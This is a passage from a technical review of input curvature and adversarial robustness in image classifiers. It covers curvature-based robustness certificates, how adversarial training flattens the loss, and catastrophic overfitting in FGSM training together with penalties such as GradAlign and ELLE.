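Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their finding that a more linear loss is more robust as the contrary of this hypothesis, but the two claims conflict less than they seem to. At ν = 0, the theorem gives a distance of c/‖g‖, which becomes arbitrarily small as the gradient grows. With c = 1, a perfectly linear loss with a gradient norm of 100 reaches the threshold after a step of 0.01, while a loss with a gradient norm of 1 and a top eigenvalue of 100 needs a step of at least 0.13. The linear argument shows that low curvature alone does not make a classifier robust, and the theorem shows that higher curvature makes it less robust for a given gradient norm.

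They do disagree about the remedy. Goodfellow and colleagues expected more nonlinear models to resist attacks better, mainly citing a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network. Such a network gives a class a high probability only near a central point, and the logarithm of that probability is a quadratic function of the image, so it curves everywhere. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the RBF network got 55.4% of the images wrong, against 99.9% for the linear softmax classifier, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. That error rate is still too high to call the network robust, and every deeper network with quadratic units that resisted attacks had a high training error.

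Another of their arguments is easier to reconcile with low curvature. A linear classifier can't be constant around each training image and still give different images different answers, while a deep network can. Such a network would have flat regions around the images and slopes between them, so its outputs would have to bend somewhere. To make the network robust, the bends should lie beyond the attacker's budget. At the end of their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues ask for models whose behaviour is "more locally stable", and a flat region around each image would provide both that stability and low curvature.

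FGSM's success on MNIST does not show that ordinary networks are linear over the budget, because a single step can fool a classifier whenever the loss rises enough, linearly or not. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the normally trained ResNet-18 far more often than FGSM did, so the network's loss was clearly not linear over a budget of 4 grey levels.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

A robustness certificate is a proven radius around an image within which no perturbation changes the classifier's answer. Let f be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of some wrong class, so f > 0 when the correct class scores higher. The simplest certificates use a Lipschitz constant L₁, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. No perturbation shorter than f(x)/L₁ can bring f down to zero. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also bases its certified radius on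 the margin between the logits and a Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing such a certificate takes a single forward pass in networks with Lipschitz limits built into their layers.

A curvature certificate limits the change of the gradient instead. Suppose a constant L₂ satisfies

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L₂‖δ‖ for every δ.

Then f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖‖δ‖ − ½L₂‖δ‖², and f stays positive within the radius

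R = ( √(‖∇f(x)‖² + 2L₂f(x)) − ‖∇f(x)‖ ) / L₂.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives this formula and takes the smallest radius over all wrong classes. The formula is the lower bound of the quadratic theorem, with f(x) in place of c and L₂ in place of ν. For f(x) = 1, a gradient norm of 1 and L₂ = 10, the radius is again 0.36. This radius is guaranteed because L₂ bounds the curvature everywhere, whereas ν describes it at only one point.

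The curvature certificate beats the Lipschitz certificate if L₂ is small enough. With two classes, the condition of Entesari and colleagues amounts to

L₂ ≤ 2L₁(L₁ − ‖∇f(x)‖) / f(x).

If the margin and the gradient norm are both 1 and L₁ = 3, the Lipschitz radius is 0.33, and the curvature certificate gives a larger radius whenever L₂ is below 12. It can't give a larger radius where the gradient norm at the image equals L₁.

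ReLU networks have no finite L₂ in general, because the gradient of a logit jumps at every kink. Replacing ReLU with a close approximation, such as a sharp softplus, does not help much, because a closer approximation has a larger L₂ and so a smaller certified radius. The certificates therefore suit networks whose activations have low curvature, such as sigmoid, tanh or ordinary softplus.

### Bounding the Hessian everywhere

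The first curvature certificate came from Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They look for the point nearest to the image x₀ at which f = 0. This is a hard problem because f is not convex, so they drop the condition f = 0 and minimize

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)

over x, for a fixed number η. At the nearest boundary point, f is zero and this expression equals half the squared distance, so its minimum can't be larger than that. Each η therefore gives a lower bound on the distance.

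The Hessian of the expression is I + η∇²f. If the eigenvalues of ∇²f are at least m at every input, where m is negative, the expression is convex for η between 0 and −1/m, and a simple iterative method finds its minimum. Singla and Feizi search for the best η by repeatedly halving the allowed range. If the minimizing point satisfies f = 0, it is the closest adversarial example, and the certificate is exact.

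The remaining task is to find m. In a two-layer network, the only terms of the Hessian that depend on the image are the second derivatives of the activations, so Singla and Feizi set each to its worst possible value and compute the extreme eigenvalues of the resulting matrices. For deeper networks, they combine limits on the activation's derivatives with products of the norms of the weight matrices. The resulting bound is tight only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can, which real layers seldom do, so it becomes looser with every layer.

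Adding the bound to the training loss as a penalty makes a large difference to certified accuracy. The table shows results on MNIST at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, for sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer. "Adversarial training" in the table uses the paper's own attack, which solves a similar convex problem.

| Layers | Standard training | Curvature penalty | Penalty and adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
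| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

The zeros mostly reflect the loose bound. For the normally trained four-layer network, the average curvature certificate was 0.0045, while the average from CROWN, a method that bounds slopes, was 0.195. The penalty raised the curvature certificate to 1.05 and CROWN's to only 0.41. It also raised the share of images with an exact certificate from 2.24% to 44.17% for the two-layer network and from 0.01% to 19.53% for the four-layer network.

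At the larger radius of 1.58, softplus networks with two, three and four layers reached certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19%. The best competing methods, which propagate bounds on each unit's value through the network, reached about 45% at every depth. Singla and Feizi say that they computed certificates on 150 randomly chosen images, which would give a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The lead with two layers is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but the lead with four layers is less certain. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels equally, a radius of 1.58 allows a change of only 0.056 per pixel, less than a quarter of the 0.25 used in the FGSM experiments on MNIST.

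Bounds that hold only near the image can be tighter. Such local bounds raised the average certificate from 0.50 to 0.58 for a normally trained two-layer network, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 for one trained adversarially with a curvature penalty of 0.01. For deeper networks, a simple local version gave no significant improvement.

Singla and Feizi argue that smooth activations may be critical for strong guarantees, because checking robustness in a ReLU network is NP-complete, while their method sometimes finds the exact answer in a smooth network. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since NP-completeness concerns the worst case and their method gives exact distances for fewer than half of the images in every network in this test. For two-layer ReLU networks, they work around the problem by bounding the logit difference from below with a quadratic function. They also prove that randomized smoothing,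 which averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of the image, bounds the curvature of the averaged classifier, though its guarantees hold only with high probability.

### Bounds layer by layer

Entesari and colleagues compute the curvature constant one layer at a time. Suppose a network first applies g and then h. (Here g is a function, not the input gradient.) By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole is the Jacobian of h, evaluated at g(x), times the Jacobian of g. Both factors change with x, and limiting each change gives

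L₂(whole) ≤ L₁(h) · L₂(g) + L₂(h) · L₁(g)².

Repeating this step gives a bound for any number of layers, including convolutional layers and residual blocks, but the bound can grow quickly with depth. Six layers with L₂ = 1 have a combined bound of 6 if each layer has L₁ = 1, and 2,016 if each has L₁ = 2. Entesari and colleagues therefore recommend layers with L₁ = 1 for efficiency, and elsewhere use a tighter estimate of L₁ than the product over layers.

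Fixing one of the two points in the definition of a Lipschitz constant at the image tightens the certificate further. This is valid because the certificate only compares the image with other points. The ordinary Lipschitz constant of tanh is 1, but with one point fixed at x = 2 it is below 0.582.

The method requires the gradient to change at a limited rate, but it doesn't require a second derivative at every point. It therefore works with the usual form of ELU, which is z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones. Its slope is continuous at zero, although its second derivative jumps there from 1 to 0.

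The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 as percentages, with budgets measured in ℓ₂ distance. "Lipschitz-based" refers to an earlier training method that enlarges the Lipschitz certificate.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 fully connected layers | Standard | 61.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
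| | Lipschitz-based | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected | Standard | 79.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Lipschitz-based | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| Layers with L₁ = 1 | No penalty | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| | Curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

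The curvature penalty gave the highest certified accuracy in all three networks and at every budget. In the convolutional network it lowered clean accuracy by almost 19 points, though the Lipschitz-based method lowered it even more. The budgets are also small. At 108/255, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can shift each by about 2 grey levels, compared with the 8 that many CIFAR-10 attacks use.

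The same constant can also be used to prove that an attack exists. A step of length a against the gradient of f lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖a − ½L₂a². If the margin and gradient norm are both 1 and L₂ = 0.1, f must reach zero within a distance of 1.06, while the certificate rules out every attack within 0.95. For one CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues used both results to place the true robust accuracy at a budget of 36/255 between 47.16% and 49.74%. But PGD had already cut the accuracy to 48.46%, a tighter upper limit than 49.74%.

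### Beyond the second derivative

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) builds on these layer-by-layer bounds to compute a constant, L₃, that limits how fast the Hessian can change. It claims the first tractable algorithm for doing so. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the quadratic approximation over a step of length a is then at most L₃a³/6, which supplies the guarantee missing from the theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

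For a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 1 and a Hessian whose eigenvalues are no larger than 1 in absolute value, the quadratic bound is 0.73. With L₃ = 1, the certified radius is 0.70, so the guarantee reduces the radius only slightly if L₃ is small. But it requires even smoother activations, which rules out ELU because its second derivative jumps at zero.

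## Does adversarial training lower input curvature?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly lowers the curvature of the loss around an image, even though it never computes a second derivative. Each training step attacks a batch of images and then lowers the loss on the attacked versions. A Taylor expansion of the adversarial loss suggests why this reduces curvature.

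### What the adversarial loss penalizes

Suppose the attacker may change an image x by any δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε. If ε is small, the best attack is close to a step along the input gradient g, δ = εg/‖g‖. Putting this step into the quadratic approximation of the loss, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) do in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, gives

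max over allowed δ of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖ + ½ε²κ, where κ = gᵀHg / ‖g‖².

The number κ is the curvature of the loss along the gradient. A step that turns slightly away from the gradient can raise the loss further, but only by order ε³, which the quadratic approximation omits. If the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, the best small step is ε · sign(g). The gradient term is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g, and the curvature term is ½ε²sᵀHs, with s = sign(g).

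Lowering the adversarial loss therefore means lowering some mix of the clean loss, the gradient norm and κ, and the weight on κ grows with the budget. The gradient and curvature terms are equal at ε = 2‖g‖/κ. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Yao and colleagues, this ε is about 0.20 on test images, where the gradient norm was 20.41 and the top eigenvalue was 200.7, and about 0.04 on training images, where they were 0.05 and 2.69. Both estimates assume that the gradient lies along the top eigenvector. Adversarial training uses the training images, so for a network that already fits them, most of the extra loss at budgets above 0.04 would come from curvature.

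The expansion contains κ, not |κ|, so negative curvature along the gradient lowers the adversarial loss. With a slope of 1 and a budget of 0.5, the loss can rise by 0.75 if κ = 2, by 0.5 if κ = 0, and by 0.25 if κ = −2. The objective therefore doesn't penalize negative curvature, whereas a penalty on the size of H would penalize curvatures of 2 and −2 equally. At almost every input to a ReLU network, the exact Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the sign matters only for smooth activations and for finite steps that cross kinks.

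κ also describes just one direction out of 3,072. Training is unlikely to leave the others alone, though. In a ReLU network, halving the logit Jacobian at unchanged probabilities halves the gradient and divides every eigenvalue of H by four. A network can therefore lower its curvature in all directions simply by making its logits less sensitive to the pixels.

### Curvature profiles before and after

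Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. They chose fine-tuning over adversarial training from scratch to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run.

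They then used finite differences to estimate all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian for each of 100 random test images, and averaged the sorted eigenvalues across images. Only a few eigenvalues were large in the original networks, and fine-tuning lowered them sharply on both data sets.

They plot the profiles without giving numerical eigenvalues, so the axes give the best estimate of how far the eigenvalues fell. For the original CIFAR-10 network, the axis runs from about −2 to 4. A second plot, comparing adversarial fine-tuning with a direct penalty on curvature, runs only from −0.04 to 0.06 and clips the original network's curve. If the largest eigenvalues come close to the top of each axis, they fell by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. On SVHN, the axis for both networks runs from −0.5 to 1.5, and there is no enlarged plot of the adversarially fine-tuned network, so the direction of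 the change is clear but not its size.

The negative end of the CIFAR-10 axis also shrank, from −2 to −0.04. A general loss of sensitivity in the logits would explain this, but the penalty on signed curvature would not lead us to expect it. The alignment between the gradient and the top eigenvector also suggests that curvature changed in many directions. If fine-tuning had flattened the loss only along the gradient, the top eigenvector would have become less aligned with the gradient. Instead, their average alignment more than doubled, so curvature in other directions probably fell even more.

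Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted slices of the decision regions, each spanned by the normal to the boundary and a random direction. After fine-tuning, the boundaries were further from the image and flatter. These plots are weaker evidence than the profiles, because a random direction is seldom close to the direction in which the boundary curves most.

The comparison of the network before and after fine-tuning lacks a control network trained for just as long on clean images. Still, extra epochs alone seem unlikely to explain a 50-fold drop in the largest eigenvalues. More seriously, the profiles don't include gradient norms, so we can't tell whether the loss became straighter or just less steep.

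### Why one attack step becomes nearly as good as twenty

Fine-tuning also changed how much an attacker gains from taking more steps. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4 on a 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, with a limit per pixel | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
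| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning used only DeepFool, so the gain against PGD is not limited to the attack that the network trained on.

Before fine-tuning, 20 steps of PGD cut accuracy by 37.8 points more than FGSM did. Afterwards the difference was 4.1 points. To see why low curvature narrows the gap, suppose that no entry of the input gradient changes sign within the budget. Every PGD step then moves each pixel value in the same direction until the value reaches its limit, so after enough steps PGD arrives at the same image that FGSM produces in one. The two attacks can end at different images only if some entries change sign along the way, and few do when the loss has low curvature.

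Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that the fine-tuned network is more robust and yet "easier to fool", meaning that simple attacks work as well as complex ones. FGSM became less effective after fine-tuning, with the network misclassifying 39% of the attacked images, down from 62%.

The small gap between FGSM and PGD is useful evidence because it concerns the attacker's budget, while the profiles depend on an unstated step size. It does not prove that the loss is linear within that budget, since a slope can grow a lot without changing sign. Both attacks also follow gradients and could fail for the same reason. When a model is trained with FGSM, the two attacks can suddenly stop agreeing, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

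### Curvature along a path between two networks

A comparison of two networks gives just two points. Zhao and colleagues got more by using mode connectivity, the finding that a simple curve through weight space can join two independently trained networks while the clean loss stays low all the way. Their curve was

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks and t runs from 0 to 1. Every t gives a complete network. The weights θ determine how the curve bends, and training chooses them to minimize the average clean loss at random values of t.

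Zhao and colleagues used VGG convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. At nine evenly spaced points on each curve, they attacked the whole test set with 10 steps of PGD, using perturbations of up to 8/255, and computed the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian by power iteration. The clean loss had no hill on any curve, but the adversarial loss did, and the hill was higher on curves with an adversarially trained network at one or both ends.

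The top eigenvalue rose and fell with the adversarial loss. The next table shows the Pearson correlations between the two, where 1 means a perfect linear relation. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with curves that minimized the adversarial loss, and ran part of it on CIFAR-100.

| Data | Networks at the two ends | Curve trained on clean loss | Curve trained on adversarial loss |
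| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Both normally trained | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | One normally, one adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both adversarially trained | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both normally trained | 0.74 | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | One normally, one adversarially trained | 0.98 | not tested |

The most informative curve connects two adversarially trained networks. The networks along it, which were trained only for low clean loss, are less robust than the two at its ends and have higher input curvature. When the curve was instead trained for low adversarial loss, the hill between the two networks disappeared. A low clean loss therefore does not guarantee low input curvature, even between two robust networks.

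The correlations are imprecise. If each is based on nine networks, the 95% confidence interval for 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring networks on a smooth curve resemble each other. Yao and colleagues found no clear relation between input curvature and robustness in their own experiments.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that the adversarial loss should rise and fall with the top eigenvalue when the gradient is aligned with the corresponding eigenvector. They assume that the clean loss at an image is the same for every network on the curve. Differentiating with respect to the image, they conclude that the gradient norm is also the same, so only the curvature term of the expansion can vary.

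The differentiation is valid only if the networks also agree at all nearby images. If they did, differentiating again would show that the Hessian is constant too, so the adversarial loss for a small budget could not change along the curve. But the measured adversarial loss has a hill along the curve. The gradient norm probably changes with the loss, so the correlation may be due as much to larger gradients as to higher curvature.

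### What is left after dividing by the gradient norm

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the Hessian norm, the gradient norm and their ratio C, which Srinivas and colleagues proposed, for a Swin-B network on ImageNet. Swin-B is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention.

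They adversarially trained a network that had ordinary pretraining, using three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. They trained another copy on clean images only, with a penalty on the gradient norm. The table gives means and standard deviations over 3,200 validation images. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients.

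| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | C | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 28.7 ± 93.8 | 10⁶ ± 10⁷ | 10⁴ ± 10⁵ | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 ± 0.67 | 0.79 ± 3.25 | 2.15 ± 1.72 | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 0.31 ± 0.44 | 0.75 ± 1.71 | 2.17 ± 1.83 | 56.16% |

The adversarially trained network's mean Hessian norm is about a million times smaller than the normally trained network's, and its mean gradient norm is about 90 times smaller. C, which divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, is still several thousand times smaller. The smaller gradient therefore accounts for only about two of the six orders of magnitude by which the Hessian norm falls.

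These averages don't describe a typical image well. In the normally trained network, the standard deviations of the Hessian norm and of C are about ten times their means, so a few images with extreme curvature largely determine the means. With 3,200 images, the standard error of the mean C is about 1,800, small enough to rule out chance as the reason for the fall. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also plotted the distribution of C on a logarithmic scale and described the same shift of more than three orders of magnitude.

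A Hessian norm of 10⁶ also can't persist over much of the attacker's budget. If it did, a step of length 0.01 along the top eigenvector would add ½ · 10⁶ · 0.01² = 50 to the loss, while guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9. Such high curvature almost certainly exists only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image. This is one reason not to compare the millionfold fall with the 50- to 100-fold fall on CIFAR-10, which was measured with finite differences on a different network.

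Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore also measured linearity over the perturbation budget. They made two copies of each image with random changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and compared the loss at a random point between the copies with the matching weighted average of their two losses. The two values are equal if the loss is linear. Over 10,000 images, the average base-10 logarithm of the squared difference was −4.57 for the normally trained network and −6.84 for the adversarially trained one, so the difference was typically about 14 times smaller after adversarial training. Random changes rarely follow the directions of high curvature, so the improvement is probably larger in the directions an attacker would choose.

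C still depends on the scale of the logits. In a ReLU network, part of its fall could come from logits that became less sensitive to the pixels without becoming straighter. Swin-B has smooth activations, so its logits can also curve, and the measurements do not separate the effect of lower sensitivity from that of straighter logits. They show only that the loss became straighter relative to its slope.

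There is more evidence that adversarial training lowers the input gradient than that it lowers curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient in publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet images. This sum was 53 times smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a normally trained one. It was 104 times smaller for Swin-B and 71 times smaller for the larger Swin-L. They measured the Hessian only for Swin-B.

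### From the clean image to the attacked one

The gradient-penalty network and the adversarially trained network have nearly the same C on clean images (2.15 and 2.17), but their robust accuracies differ by 4.6 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the gradient penalty overfits to the clean images, and a further experiment supports this explanation. They moved 1,000 images in small steps towards their PGD-attacked versions and measured the loss, the gradient and C along the way.

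At the clean images, the two networks again had similar gradients and curvature. A short way towards the attacked image, C rose much more in the gradient-penalty network than in the adversarially trained one, and the gradient-penalty network's loss and gradient norm soon became larger too. To save time, the estimates used just two steps of power iteration, which can underestimate the Hessian norm, but the procedure was the same for both networks.

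Adversarial training lowers the loss at the attacked image, so it also discourages the slope from increasing between the clean image and the attacked one. A penalty on the gradient at the clean image does not directly limit the slope farther away. The small-budget expansion does not capture this difference because all its terms are evaluated at the clean image.

Even in the adversarially trained network, the loss is not linear over the whole perturbation budget. Both the loss and the gradient norm increased considerably between the clean and the attacked image, which is consistent with a C of 2.17. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by 4/255 is a step of length 6.1. Over such a step, the quadratic term can be up to ½ · 2.17 · 6.1 ≈ 6.6 times the product of the gradient norm and the step length.

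## When does input curvature rise during adversarial training?

Input curvature can rise partway through adversarial training, and the network then loses robustness too. In catastrophic overfitting, this takes about an epoch and mostly affects training with single-step attacks. Robust overfitting is slower and also affects PGD training.

### How bending the loss defeats FGSM training

FGSM training is popular because it needs only two backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, while ten-step PGD training needs eleven. But FGSM training lowers the loss at only one point per image, the end of a single long step.

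Suppose the loss at an image is 0.2 and rises in a straight line to 1.2 at the end of the FGSM step. Training can lower the final loss to 0.2 in two ways. It can flatten the slope, so the loss is 0.2 along the whole step, or it can keep the slope at the image and bend the loss, so it rises to 0.7 halfway and falls back to 0.2 at the end. The FGSM training loss is the same in both cases, and would be the same even with a peak of 5.2. PGD takes shorter steps and stops near the peak, where the gradient changes sign, so the next weight update lowers the peak.

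The quadratic expansion of the adversarial loss contains the same loophole. If the curvature κ along the gradient is −2‖g‖/ε, the gradient and curvature terms cancel, however large the gradient is. In a ReLU network, the loss can bend downward only at kinks. The exact input Hessian does not capture these bends, so detecting them requires a measurement over a finite step.

With thousands of pixels, a network can do this in even more ways. The signs of the gradient at the image can lead FGSM to a harmless corner of the allowed region while other corners still fool the classifier. The network is then in effect training on slightly altered clean images, and nothing in the training loss keeps the slope low.

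The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes training examples consistent with this explanation. Some single-step adversarial examples had a lower loss than the original images, although the attack is supposed to raise the loss. A few of these examples appeared before the collapse, and penalizing them prevented it.

### The collapse of gradient alignment

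Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 during FGSM training with a budget of 8/255. Until around epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was finding almost the worst point within the budget. Then test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Within the same epoch, gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

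Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw the collapse in a shallow network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with a budget of 10/255. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. On a clean image, its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it were mostly off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the input gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters like this in deep networks.

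Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the budget, and thought that the more varied examples prevented the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's length. At a budget of 8/255, the random start shortens the perturbation about as much as cutting the FGSM step to 7/255 does. With early stopping, FGSM with this shorter step and no randomness reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for ordinary FGSM. The random start only postpones the collapse, since networks trained with it still collapsed at a budget of 10/255. *SORA* (2026) also reviews methods that adapt the step size during training, in one case separately for each image.

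### Penalties that keep the loss linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty that adds a multiple of one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss. A network can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking its gradients. They compared GradAlign with a penalty on the squared gradient norm and with CURE, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed to penalize the change in the gradient between two points. The table shows accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping.

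| Training on CIFAR-10 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and gradient norm penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevent the collapse, and they differ by less than a point. At 16/255, the gradient norm penalty becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points across runs, while the two penalties on changes in the gradient still prevent the collapse in every run. A small slope at the image is evidently not enough when the perturbation budget is large. GradAlign also prevents the collapse at 32/255, but clean accuracy is only 23%.

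GradAlign makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM, because it needs double backpropagation. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid this cost with a penalty called ELLE that uses only loss values. It draws two random points x_a and x_b within the budget and a third point x_c = (1 − a)x_a + a·x_b between them, and penalizes

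| ℓ(x_c) − (1 − a)ℓ(x_a) − aℓ(x_b) |².

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used this comparison to measure linearity. For a smooth loss and nearby points, the difference before squaring is about ½a(1 − a) times the second derivative along x_b − x_a, so the penalty acts on curvature without requiring a Hessian.

A full training run on CIFAR-10 took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when the linearity error rises more than two standard deviations above its past average, then gradually reduces it. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

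| Training on CIFAR-10 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| FGSM and ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| FGSM and ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.95% | 24.77% |

ELLE's advantage is speed more than robustness. In their own experiments, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.56% accuracy with GradAlign under AutoAttack at 16/255, more than either version of ELLE. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find GradAlign settings that worked well at large budgets. ELLE also needs more memory because each training image requires forward passes on three extra points.

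ELLE's benefit is clearest in long training at large perturbation budgets. With a wide ResNet trained for 200 epochs at a budget of 26/255, ELLE kept 14.25% accuracy under PGD, while N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step, fell to zero. At 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse and reached 41.86%, against 39.41% for ELLE. The penalty therefore lowers accuracy when it is not needed to prevent collapse. On ImageNet at 8/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under PGD from 13.32% to 14.58%, about the size of the variation between runs, and lowered clean accuracy from 43.29% to 38.04%.

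### Is lost linearity a cause or a symptom?

If the loss were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, FGSM would find the worst point, and a network that resisted FGSM would also resist PGD. Catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists FGSM but fails against PGD, therefore requires the loss to become less linear. It is less clear what starts this process and how much linearity a network can lose before catastrophic overfitting occurs.

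*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) uses a simple network and concludes that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. Measurements by Abad Rocamora and colleagues are consistent with this. During the first 15 epochs, the linearity error was ten times larger with plain FGSM training than with ELLE, but the FGSM network had not yet collapsed.

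Measurements taken once per epoch make it hard to tell whether a network loses linearity before it loses robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, therefore saved networks every 25 to 100 batches and measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this cosine to be closely correlated with gradient alignment. Over three training runs, it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, which suggests that linearity is lost first. The real lead may be shorter, because those curves are smoothed and, in a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint before the collapse.

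Pan looks for the cause in the weights. A moving average of the weights, kept during training, gave a network that stayed robust while the current network's robustness collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. As in the example with the bent loss, the FGSM training loss is nearly the same for the robust network and the fragile one. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the fragile region because training on this loss does almost nothing to keep them out.

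This account is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the drift. According to Pan, the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction and eventually shifts the average too, which is hard to explain by random noise alone. The near-constant training loss is also hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw, which should lower the loss considerably. If training slightly but steadily favored a more curved loss, that would explain the direction of the drift and partly reconcile the two findings.

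Resetting the weights to their average whenever validation robustness drops helps some methods. Pan combined resets with a penalty on the difference between the logits of clean and attacked images. Adding the resets cut the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 reached 50.45%. Resets fail for plain FGSM training, so they don't replace the smoothing penalty.

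The collapsed networks also showed gradient masking. Robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under an attack with three small steps, but PGD with ten steps broke the network. A weak attack can therefore make a network look more robust when it has in fact catastrophically overfitted.

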